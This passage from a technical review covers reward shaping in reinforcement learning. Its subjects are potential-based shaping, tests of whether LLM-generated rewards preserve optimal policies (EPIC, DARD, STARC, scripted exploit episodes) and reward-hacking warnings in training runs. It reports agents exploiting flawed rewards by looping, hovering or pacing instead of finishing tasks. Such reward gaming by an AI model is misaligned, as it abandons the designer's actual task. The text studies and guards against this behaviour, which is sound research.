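Jenner and colleagues prove that this split always exists and is unique once each transition has a weight. In their calculus, potential-based shaping is a gradient, and every reward on a finite set of transitions is the sum of a gradient and a remainder with zero divergence. Zero divergence means that, for each state, the remainders on outgoing transitions add up to γ times the sum of the remainders on incoming transitions. For cell A, the remainder is 0.098 on the way in and 0.088 on the way out, and 0.9 × 0.098 = 0.088. The weights affect the size of the remainder but not whether it is zero.

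The terminal potential is easy to get wrong here too. If a program solves for the potential of the finish as another unknown, it can set that potential to −1.05 and satisfy all three equations exactly. A bonus of any size would then pass the test. Jenner and colleagues model a terminal state as one that leads only to itself. With no reward there, its equation is γΦ − Φ = 0, so the potential must be zero.

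A nonzero residual shows that F is not safe for every task reward. To find out whether it is safe for the actual one, the reviewer can add an unknown scale λ:

R + F = λR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the loop, solving the equation at γ = 0.9 gives λ = 0.053. On these three moves, adding the bonus is the same as shaping the task reward and multiplying it by 0.053, so the optimal policy doesn't change. At γ = 0.99, λ is −8.95. A negative scale reverses the ranking of policies, so looping becomes best. The same equation works for a replacement reward, which takes the place of R + F on the left. In larger environments, usually no λ solves the equation exactly, and we can't tell from the residual whether the optimal policy changes.

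Recorded data make the test harder because a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so each recorded transition adds one equation and one new unknown. A potential Φ that can take any value in any state will therefore fit any reward. The reviewer has to restrict Φ, for instance to a small neural network, and measure the residual on transitions not used in the fit. A large residual may mean only that the network can't represent the right potential. The state also has to include any variables the reward code stores between steps.

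Jenner and colleagues also define a local check that takes less computation, which they call the curl. It compares two-step paths that start in the same state and end in the same state, such as right-then-down and down-then-right in a grid. A potential-based term gives both paths the same discounted total. A difference proves that the term isn't potential-based, but finding no difference proves the term safe only if any two moves from a state can lead to a common state one step later. The two-cell loop lacks this property and has no two different paths to compare, so the bonus passes the check.

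### Distances between rewards

Researchers have also built distances that compare two whole rewards and ignore differences due to shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

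Here S and S′ are independently drawn random states, and A is a random action. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 1. The reward for leaving s falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts this average, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly negatively correlated ones.

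*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scaling, shaping and constant shifts as the changes that EPIC ignores, and describes all three as policy-preserving. But a constant shift preserves the optimal policy only if the task never ends or the agent keeps receiving the constant after it ends. If generated code adds 0.02 to the reward at every step of an episode, then at γ = 0.99 never finishing becomes better than earning 1 for success. EPIC still gives a distance of zero between the original and shifted rewards if it is calculated only over steps before the episode ends. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to include the terminal state, with its zero reward, in the sample.

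EPIC also evaluates the reward for moves between states that no action connects. Gleave and colleagues wanted this, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible elsewhere. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward is unreliable on such moves. A home robot never teleports across the room during training, so the reward model's score for teleporting is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, changes how the formula draws its random states:

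C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair two states that the agent can't move directly between, but Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to such pairs. In their two simulated environments, DARD predicted agents' performance better than EPIC did.

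*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three states form a ring, and two rewards are zero for every possible move but differ on impossible ones. DARD assigns the two rewards a positive distance, although every policy earns zero under both.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that ignore redistribution over next states as well as shaping and scaling. One version picks any fixed policy π, calculates its value function V under each reward, and uses

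c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities. This is how much better or worse action a is than what π does on average in state s. STARC divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected return under the two rewards. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the second reward, then switching from π₁ to π₂ costs at most

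J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

under the first. There is also always some such pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). The positive constants U and L don't depend on the rewards. EPIC has an upper bound for optimal policies, but it can be very loose. It multiplies the distance by 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at γ = 0.99, and then by the size of the reward and a factor for how well the sample covers the relevant transitions.

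### What a nonzero distance means

Two rewards can have a positive STARC distance and still share an optimal policy. STARC's lower bound guarantees that they rank some pair of policies differently, but both policies in that pair may be bad. The distance is zero only when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, whereas policy invariance concerns only which policies are optimal.

Suppose an agent makes one choice between three routes. The task reward assigns them 3, 2 and 1, and the generated reward assigns them 3, 1 and 2. The first route is best under both, but the STARC distance is 0.5, computed with a uniformly random policy π and Euclidean distance, and halved so that the maximum is 1. If the task reward is instead 3, 2.99 and 0, and the generated reward swaps the first two values, the optimal route changes, but the distance is only about 0.003 and the agent loses 0.01 in task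 reward. The distance is therefore more useful for bounding the loss in task reward than for detecting a change in the optimal policy.

The scale is also easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a halved STARC distance and puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5. This looks like a mistake if the distance is Euclidean, because two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, and half of that is about 0.71.

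Gleave and colleagues built a 3 × 3 grid world with two rewards, Path and Cliff, that are 0.27 apart under EPIC. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy under Cliff follows the top row despite a penalty of 1, because the middle row risks a fall with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance therefore reflects a difference that matters only when the agent can slip, and whether it is a false alarm depends on where the designer plans to use the reward.

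To see how well distances predict losses, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states, small enough to calculate everything exactly. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimizing the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. In a simulated reaching task with continuous states, they had to estimate STARC from samples. The estimated distance between a reward and a potential-based variant of itself was 0.90 on a scale up to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. Sampling noise always adds to the estimate, so researchers can use these estimates to rank candidate rewards but not to certify that a difference is pure shaping.

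The choice of transitions matters just as much. In a maze where the agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal, Gleave and colleagues tested a reward they designed called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal itself. With transitions from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than a learned reward's distance of 0.036. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. With transitions from an expert, Mirage's distance fell to 0.00005, because experts never go near the spot. With a mixture of expert and random movement, it was 0.397.

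A generated reward can have a flaw like Mirage's in code that runs only in rare states. Reading the code for conditions that the sample never triggers takes little effort and can help catch such a flaw, but this isn't possible when the reward is stored as a neural network.

### Solving a small version, or finding a counterexample

If the environment is small enough, a reviewer can test policy invariance directly. The reviewer applies Bellman's equation repeatedly to find the optimal value of every action under the task reward and under the generated reward, then compares the full set of best actions in each state. Comparing one policy per reward is not enough, because a solver picks arbitrarily among tied actions. The reviewer can also calculate how much task reward the new optimal policy loses, since an added term that only breaks a tie violates policy invariance without losing any task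 reward.

The result holds only for the environment and discount factor that the reviewer solved. Path and Cliff would pass on a dry floor and fail on a slippery one. The layout can also change the result, as it did in Booth and colleagues' grid world, so a small version of the task should keep the long detours and dead ends of the full one. The reviewer should also solve the small version under several transition probabilities.

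A potential-based term gives all complete episodes from the same starting state the same discounted total of F. In larger environments, a reviewer can therefore prove that a term isn't potential-based by finding two such episodes with different totals. To prove that the optimal policy has also changed, the reviewer has to find behavior that earns less than the optimal policy under the task reward but more than that policy under the generated reward.

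Short scripts can test for such behavior without training an agent. Natural candidates are standing still, walking in a circle, repeatedly picking up and dropping an object, waiting beside the goal, and ending the episode early. For example, a reward like the flooded one from the key-and-door task might give 0.02 for every forward step, with γ = 0.99. An agent next to the goal then gets a discounted return of at most 1.02 by finishing. If it instead turns around and paces a six-cell corridor forever, its return is about 1.41, even with two steps spent turning at each end. Finishing is optimal for the task, so the script's higher return proves that the optimal policy has changed.

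Wang and colleagues automatically check generated code by executing each function on dummy inputs, sending crashes back to the language model, and blocking all but a few built-in operations. None of these checks tests whether the reward changes the optimal policy. Scripted episodes could run at the same point in the process, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a training run.

Scripts find only the exploits that someone thought of. The harder a reviewer searches without finding a counterexample, the more reassuring the result, but it proves nothing about behavior the search didn't cover.

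### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

All the tests so far need a task reward. When a generated reward replaces it and no formal statement of the task exists, a designer can still compare a person's ranking of recorded trajectories with the ranking the generated reward gives them. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025 to measure how well the two rankings agree. This measure comes closer to the designer's intention than any distance from a task reward, because the task reward may itself be wrong.

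A small example shows how such a comparison works. Suppose a designer watches four episodes of the door-opening robot and ranks them from best to worst. The generated reward gives these returns:

| Episode | Designer's rank | Return under the generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door quickly | 1 | 1.5 |
| Opens it after hovering at the handle | 2 | 1.9 |
| Reaches the handle but doesn't open the door | 3 | 1.2 |
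| Stands still | 4 | 0.1 |

The four episodes form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs they agree on minus the share they disagree on, which here is 0.67. But the one disagreement is about which episode is best, and the reward ranks hovering first. If the rankings had disagreed only about the two worst episodes, tau would still have been 0.67, but the reward would have ranked the correct episode first. A designer should check which pairs the rankings disagree on as well as the score.

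The episodes should all begin in the same state. A potential-based term subtracts the potential of the starting state from an episode's return, so it can reorder episodes with different starts even though it does not change the optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues measured this effect with a related method that correlates episodes' total returns under two rewards. Their agent moved along a line towards the origin from varying starting points. For a sparse reward and an equivalent shaped version, the method gave a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave less than 0.001.

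If people never see an episode in which the robot hovers at the handle forever, their rankings may match the generated reward's perfectly even though endless hovering is still the optimal policy under that reward. Adding the scripted exploits to the episodes they rank would help. The same kind of comparison can be made for rewards on the steps of a language model's reasoning.

### Warnings from training runs

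Most systems that generate rewards use training results to check them. Wang and colleagues use explicit rules for this check. After each short trial, their system warns of possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. A third rule looks for stalled progress, but it requires more than 1,000 episodes and so cannot apply in the standard 500-episode trials.

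The hacking warning detected real flooding, but it also raised false alarms. When Wang and colleagues removed it, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while success on DoorKey-8×8 barely changed, from 93% to 95%. Each average comes from only three runs. Probably, agents were making useful progress but rarely finishing yet, and the warning led Haiku to rewrite a reward that was working.

The rule failed in the running and hopping tasks because they have no success check. The recorded success rate was always zero while the average reward was around 2,000, so the warning appeared after every trial, and Haiku kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that is triggered by a falling or flat return. This stopped the false warnings but didn't reliably improve the agents.

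The cutoffs have no clear best setting either. Lowering the reward cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced average success on DoorKey-8×8 from 94% to 80% but raised it on KeyCorridor from 53% to 74%, with very large differences between runs. Trial length seemed to matter more on KeyCorridor, where all three runs reached 100% success with trials of 800 episodes, compared with an average of 40% with trials of 500.

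No fixed cutoff on the total reward can test for policy invariance. Multiplying the whole reward by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can trigger the warning, and so can adding a safe shaping term. If the potential is −1 at the start and never positive, a correct potential-based term adds at least 1 to the total of every completed episode, so even an agent that always fails would trigger the warning. A reward whose optimal policy is badly wrong, however, triggers no warning until an agent finds the exploit. Wang and colleagues call the rule an operational heuristic, not proof of reward hacking.

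*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards more carefully by copying one partly trained agent for each candidate, training each copy briefly on its own reward, and scoring all the copies on the task. The copies share the same training history, so differences in early luck don't affect the comparison. A result counts as informative if the same candidate wins most of the repeated comparisons and its winning margin is clearly positive.

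In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, no comparison at the earliest checkpoint was informative. By the second checkpoint, longer trials produced the same winner every time. At the third, one reward won in trials of 50 and 100 updates and another won in trials of 400 updates, and all three results counted as informative. Repeated agreement therefore shows that a result is stable for a given amount of training, but a different reward may win with more.

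The best reward also changed as agents improved. With one set of rewards written by a language model, switching from one reward to another after 50 epochs gave a peak success score of 0.64, compared with 0.21 for training on a single reward. With another generated set, the scores were closer, at 0.21 with switching and 0.15 without. On a cube-stacking task, every agent failed, so the rewards could not be ranked. Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to decide when to use a reward, and a brief trial shows only which reward helps a particular agent at that point in training.

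### A changed optimum or failed learning?

Suppose an agent trained on a generated reward succeeds in 5% of episodes. It may have found a policy that earns more generated reward than succeeding does, or it may have failed to find the successful policy, which would have earned more. The success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, but they need different fixes. In the first, more training will make the problem worse. In the second, the designer might need more training, better exploration or a different learning algorithm.

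An agent can also behave well under a flawed reward. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach states A, B and C, which its user prefers in that order. If the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the worst state. In their maze experiments, they also learned rewards from demonstrations while training an agent alongside each one. These agents did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

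A reviewer can separate the two explanations for failure by scoring a successful policy and the failed one under the generated reward. The successful policy can come from a script, a human demonstration or an agent trained on a different reward. Both policies need to start from the same states, and the reviewer should use the discount factor from training. If the failed policy earns more than the best policy for the task, the generated reward has changed the optimum. If the successful policy earns more, the agent hadn't found the optimum, so learning is at least part of the problem. The reward could still be at fault in that case, because a third policy that also fails the task might earn more than both.

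A follow-up experiment looks for that third policy. The reviewer starts training from the successful policy, still on the generated reward, and records both the generated return and task success:

| Generated return | Task success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Stays high | No conflict found so far |
| Rising | Falling | The agent is finding behavior that earns more without success |
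| Falling | Falling | Training is unstable |

The learner's value estimates need time to adjust to the generated reward before its policy starts to change. Otherwise, wrong estimates could immediately ruin a good policy, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the reward was at fault.

The loop example shows why the scores are necessary. Two agents could both move back and forth between A and B forever, with the same code and the same bonus of 0.2. The agent trained at γ = 0.99 would have learned the optimal policy for its reward, but the agent trained at γ = 0.9 would not.

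## Having the model score states instead of writing rewards

A designer can avoid many of these tests by having the language model score how promising each state is instead of writing the reward. The scores serve as the potential Φ, and a few lines of fixed code add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward. The designer has to check those lines only once, whereas a system like Eureka produces new reward code in every round. If the conditions on terminal states, subgoals and stored experience hold, a wrong score can slow learning but can't change which policy is optimal.

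### From image pairs to a shaping term

Müller and Kudenko built VLM-PBRS on this principle for simulated robot arms. For each task, a person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The robot first moves without guidance for 10,000 steps while the system saves camera images. The system then repeats four steps:

1. After every 4,000 steps of training, it draws 20 random pairs of saved images and shows each pair to a vision-language model. The prompt asks what the images have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is closer to it. The model answers 0 for the first image, 1 for the second or −1 for no difference.
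2. A neural network learns to give each image a score r that fits these preference labels.
3. Fixed code turns the score into a potential and the potential into a shaping term.
4. The agent continues training on the task reward plus the shaping term, using soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robot control.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 0 is

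P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)).

If two images score 0 and 1, for example, the model predicts a 73% chance that the label favors the higher-scoring image. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible.

The third step squeezes each score into a fixed range with a sigmoid function:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))),

with Φ = 0 at terminal states. A score of −1 gives a potential of 0.24, and a score of 1 gives 0.66. With γ = 0.99, moving from the lower-scoring state to the higher one earns 0.41, and moving back loses 0.42.

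The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score fits the labels equally well. Because the scores then pass through a sigmoid, the same labels could produce quite different potentials. This would be a serious flaw in a reward, but in a potential it affects only the speed of learning.

### Learning from unreliable labels

Müller and Kudenko tested the system on four tabletop tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, and on three tasks in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The task reward was 1 for each step the target object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasted 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in the kitchen. The choice of terminal potential hardly matters here, because discounting reduces a final potential of 0.9 to at most 0.05, while holding the object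 in place for most of an episode earns a return in the dozens.

They compared four rewards, with five training runs for each:

- the sparse task reward alone
- a hand-made dense reward based on exact distances between the gripper, the object and the goal
- RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, here added to the task reward
- VLM-PBRS.

The measure was the discounted task return, not the success rate, so an agent that succeeds slowly or doesn't stay at the goal scores lower.

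The system used small vision-language models that run on a single graphics card. To check the models' labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert runs and asked the models for a preference on every pair, in both orders. A model that always chose the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct labels | VLM-PBRS compared with the task reward alone |
|---|---|---|
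| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than the hand-made dense reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |

On the button and window tasks, all VLM-PBRS runs approached the optimal policy within the first 200,000 of a million steps. Learning in the kitchen was slower and less reliable because the robot has more joints to control, even though the labels there were better.

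The model used for Meta-World chose the second image at least 80% of the time, and 94% of the time on the window task. This bias did less damage than one might expect because the system presents pairs in random order. A fixed preference for the second image therefore favors no particular state and mostly pulls the scores together. If every score is close to zero, every potential is close to 0.45, and the shaping term is about −0.0045 per step whatever the agent does, so it does little to either guide or mislead the agent.

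Labels that are consistently wrong are a harder test. For the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate, with 20 training runs at each rate. When every label was wrong, the potential rose as the robot got further from success. These agents started out worse than agents without shaping but still learned to open the door and eventually did better than the unshaped agents. Learning was clearly faster only when at least 60% of the labels were correct.

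Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading shaping may have made exploration more efficient. This could be because all the potentials are positive, which encourages an agent to try unfamiliar actions. But the experiment doesn't show that wrong labels are always harmless. Agents can correct a misleading potential here because they sometimes open the door by accident. In a task where accidental success is much rarer, the same potential could keep an agent away from the goal throughout training.

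### The same labels used directly as a reward

RL-VLM-F helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light-switch tasks, it interfered with learning a good policy. Label accuracy doesn't explain the pattern, since using the score directly helped on the window task, where 54.7% of labels were correct, and hurt on the burner task, where 70.2% were correct.

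Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures to labeling errors that reward the wrong behavior. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the failed policies with successful ones under the learned reward, so it isn't clear that the errors changed the optimal policy. They list a sigmoid output for the score network in their settings. If this applies to RL-VLM-F too, the added reward is between 0 and 1 per step, and it would be hard for that to outweigh the task reward of 1 per step at the goal.

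For example, suppose a robot in a 500-step episode can stay where it is, at a score of 0.9, or spend 50 steps passing through states scored 0.3 to reach the goal. Staying is worth 89 at γ = 0.99. If the network scores the goal at 0.5, going there is worth 102 and is the better plan. If it scores the goal at only 0.2, going there is worth 84, and the optimal robot never completes the task. The network has to misjudge the goal badly before the optimum changes. When the errors are smaller, a robot that stays put may have settled in a high-scoring state before finding the goal.

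The comparison also doesn't test RL-VLM-F at its best. RL-VLM-F's designers intended it for tasks with no task reward and used a second query to extract each label. Müller and Kudenko gave it the same small models and single query as their own system. Their results show that the potential-based form better tolerates labels produced this way, which is the claim that matters for their method.

### Rankings without a task reward

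Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, also learned a Bradley–Terry score σ, but from a language model's rankings of states described in text. Their agent receives

r = σ(s′) − σ(s).

The subtraction is meant to make unreliable rankings produce small rewards. If the language model ranks the same two states several times and favors each equally often, both states get the same score, and moving between them earns no reward.

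Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial errors in *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, a workshop version of the same work. In a grid world with two locked doors, rankings that were 60% correct gave a return of zero with one query per pair and a nearly optimal return with ten. Repeated queries could average out these errors because they were random, but they would not remove a consistent error in how a model interprets the task. In a hopping task, the prompt asked for comparisons of speed, and weaker models ended up encouraging the robot to go faster instead of simply forward. Using the scores directly as rewards worked better in this task.

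GPT-4's rankings were 98% to 100% correct in the grid worlds, and agents trained with the difference reward based on its rankings learned fastest and reached the highest return. Agents trained on rankings from the two weakest models failed in both grid worlds that had locked doors.

Lin and colleagues call their reward a potential-based shaping function. Müller and Kudenko object that it departs from the potential-based framework and can therefore lead to suboptimal policies. They are right that the framework's guarantee of preserving the optimal policy doesn't apply, because the formula omits the discount factor γ and the agent receives no task reward whose optimum could be preserved.

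But Lin and colleagues wanted a reward that works without a separate task reward, and the exact form would be useless for this because it gives every policy the same return. Their version keeps the final state's score in the total, which gives the agent a reason to reach the goal. The disagreement is partly about the word "potential", which they use for a score whose differences guide the agent, without claiming that it preserves a separate task.

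*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a thesis that extends the method, reports that agents exploit score differences unless the designer also subtracts a penalty at every step. A small ranking error could cause this. Suppose the goal scores 0.8 and the state beside it scores 0.9. Finishing then earns −0.1 and waiting earns 0, so the agent waits. With a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, finishing earns −0.11 and waiting forever earns a discounted total of −1, so the agent does better by finishing.

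In a task that ends at the goal, a step penalty is a sparse way to state the objective of finishing soon. One could treat it as the task reward and add the scores in the exact form, with γ and a terminal potential of zero, and the guarantee would then apply. This would work for the grid worlds but not for the pole-balancing task that Lin and colleagues also used. An episode of that task ends when the pole falls, so an optimal agent facing a step penalty would drop the pole at once.

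The thesis also applies the method to teams, scoring each agent separately and giving an agent zero reward on any step when it stays still. This rule creates a new loophole because an agent's score depends partly on what its teammates do. Suppose an agent moves and raises its score from 0.2 to 0.6, earning 0.4. If it then stays still while a teammate's move lowers its score back to 0.2, it loses nothing, and it can earn another 0.4 by raising the score again. The experiments don't suggest that agents found this loophole. Agents trained with rankings from GPT-4o learned faster than agents trained on team rewards in a task where two agents had to operate separate switches.

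### Potentials from plans

In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models for plans and rewarded agents for following them, in addition to a task reward for reaching the goal. In longer tasks, such as fetching a key, charging a robot and opening a door, the plan is a list of subgoals, and the potential is the number the agent has completed.

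The paper writes the shaping term as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the learner uses γ = 0.99. To see what this does, suppose a task has five subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, and the agent has completed four:

| Version of the shaping term | Finish now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| No γ, final potential of 5 | 1 + 5 − 4 = 2 | 0 |
| No γ, final potential of 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
| With γ, final potential of 0 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −4 |

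If the code keeps counting subgoals at the end, as in the top row, the agent still has an incentive to finish. The missing γ then favors routes that complete subgoals early, which probably does little harm when every subgoal is necessary. But if someone tidied up this code by setting the final potential to zero without also adding γ, the agent would never finish.

In short grid-world tasks, the plan is a list of individual actions, and the potential belongs to a state and action together. Here the shaping term is

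F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ.

This looks backward, but the discounted terms still cancel. In an endless task, only a constant remains. If the episode ends, the potential of the last action stays in the total as a bonus. Since a good plan's last action reaches the goal, the bonus mostly rewards success, but it can favor a route that ends as planned over a quicker one that doesn't.

Language models were poor at planning individual actions. Four models, asked for a whole plan at once on each of three tasks, produced a valid plan in only two of the twelve combinations. Results improved when a program rejected impossible actions and asked again, but writing such a program requires knowing the rules of the environment. Shaping with complete plans sped up learning most in a task with a key and a door, and made no clear difference in an empty room. Incomplete plans of individual actions didn't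 help, but in the longer tasks a plan made of subgoals helped even when only one subgoal was correct.

### Potentials from background knowledge and progress scores

In *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked a language model for a more general assessment. They gave it recordings of an exploring agent without telling it about any task. They tried three kinds of potential. In the first, the model writes code that assigns values to states. In the second, it compares short stretches of behavior, and a network learns scores from the comparisons. In the third, it suggests goals, and the potential measures how closely the agent's situation matches them.

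One potential can then serve many tasks. In grid worlds, potentials built from recordings of tasks whose targets were never keys or purple objects still sped up learning to find both. They also helped in tasks that required picking objects up or visiting two in order. All queries to the language model took place before training and cost between $18 and $90 with GPT-4. Potential-based shaping suits such general advice because a bonus for approaching objects, for example, can't override the task reward.

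Zhang and colleagues use the correct formula, which includes γ. Their potentials can depend on the last few steps as well as the current state, which is safe as long as the code subtracts the same potential it added on arrival. If it recalculates that potential from a different stretch of history, the two values could fail to cancel. Their proof assumes that episodes never end and doesn't set the final potential to zero, so part of that potential can remain in the total reward. The effect should be small for the potential based on suggested goals, because its values can't exceed 1 and the training settings multiply the task reward by 10.

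Hounwanou and colleagues use progress scores as potentials, and these scores depend on a language model's plan of subgoals. Even without the mismatch in their formula when the subgoal changes, the scores could be no more useful than the plan.

In a separate test of the planner on 20 grid-world tasks, Qwen-2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, gave a readable plan every time but covered only 54.8% of the subgoals in plans written by people. Its plans averaged 8.0 subgoals, compared with about 3.6 in the human plans, and an average of 5.3 matched nothing in the human plan. Many of these described single movements, such as turning to face a wall.

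This caused trouble in a small training test. The program that detected completed subgoals looked for phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door", which the plans didn't use. None of the agents advanced past the first subgoal in any of the three runs. They succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent, although three short runs are too few to establish a difference. If shaping had been on, the potential would have measured progress towards the first subgoal throughout. A correct formula would have preserved the optimal policy but given the agent almost no useful guidance.

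Hounwanou and colleagues left shaping disabled because scoring both states at every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Reusing each score on the next step would remove about half of the queries. VLM-PBRS trains a small network to imitate the labels, so it needs only about 5,000 comparisons in a million steps.

The routes compare as follows, going by the formulas their authors print:

| What the model provides | Task reward kept? | Shaping term | Does it preserve the optimal policies? |
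|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between images (VLM-PBRS) | Yes | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the end | Yes, for each version of the potential |
| Rankings of described states | No | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | There is no task reward to preserve |
| Plan of subgoals | Yes | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Not guaranteed |
| Plan of actions | Yes | Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)/γ | Only if the task never ends |
| Background knowledge | Yes | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Only if the task never ends or Φ = 0 at the end |
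| Progress towards a subgoal g | Yes | γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g) | Only if g never changes, with the same condition on endings |

### What the restriction costs

A potential can't define the task, so these methods need a separate success check. The check is easy to build in a simulator, because the program has access to every object's position. On a real robot, building a reliable check may be most of the work.

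A potential also can't change which of two ways of succeeding is optimal. Suppose a robot can open a microwave in 20 steps by knocking over a mug, or in 25 steps by going around it. With a reward of 1 on opening and γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth about 0.82 and 0.78. A vision-language model might well give low scores to images with a spilled mug. If those scores are used as a potential, the agent loses reward when it spills the mug but gets it back by the end of the episode, so the faster route is still better by 0.04. A direct penalty of 0.1 for the spill would have made the careful route optimal. Using the scores as a potential keeps the model's mistakes from changing the optimal behavior, but it does the same to the model's correct judgments about what the designer wants, so a designer who cares about the mug has to include it in the task reward.

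The potential leaves out some information about the state. A single image doesn't show how fast an arm is moving or how hard it is pressing, and one fixed camera may not capture the handle. Müller and Kudenko suggest using short videos instead of single images. The missing information makes the guidance less useful but doesn't affect the guarantee.

The slowdown in learning is harder to measure. Müller and Kudenko expect their method to learn more slowly in general than a ready-made dense reward, because it has to learn the potential during training. It clearly fell short of the dense reward on the door and drawer tasks but did better on the button task, where they think the hand-made reward may have led to suboptimal policies. Neither result isolates the effect of the potential-based form, since the dense reward used exact distances and VLM-PBRS had only noisy labels. A fairer test would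 compare the dense reward with a potential built from the same exact distances.

Bahrpeyma's review found no method that both selects its shaping by measured return and preserves the optimal policy exactly. Systems like Eureka select rewards by performance but don't restrict their form, while VLM-PBRS restricts the form but uses whatever potential its labels produce. The code-writing version of Zhang and colleagues' method comes closer, since the language model revises its potential over 20 rounds. But the feedback in each round shows the values the code gives to recorded behavior, not how well an agent learns with that potential.

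The theorem allows potential-based shaping to be combined with a search over candidates. A language model could write 16 potentials, fixed code could turn each into a shaping term, and the system could keep the one whose agent earned the most task reward. The search could still overfit to one learning algorithm, as people did in Booth and colleagues' study. Agents trained with other algorithms would then learn more slowly, but their optimal policies would not change, because all 16 candidates have the same ones.

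## Converting an arbitrary reward into one that preserves the optimal policy

A designer who already has a dense reward that works, perhaps the best result of a long search over generated code, may not want to start again with potentials. Several methods convert a finished reward function into a form meant to preserve the optimal policy.

### Learning a potential from advice

Advice about actions is awkward to express as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage one action in one state, and gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and all others 0. The agent loses that potential on the next step, so without discounting the recommended action earns −1. To make it earn +1, the expert would have to set the potentials of the state-action pairs that follow, which requires knowing how the environment works.

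Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning the potential instead. Call the advice reward R†. While the agent learns its ordinary action values, a second value function Φ learns from −R† as its reward. The agent trains on the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

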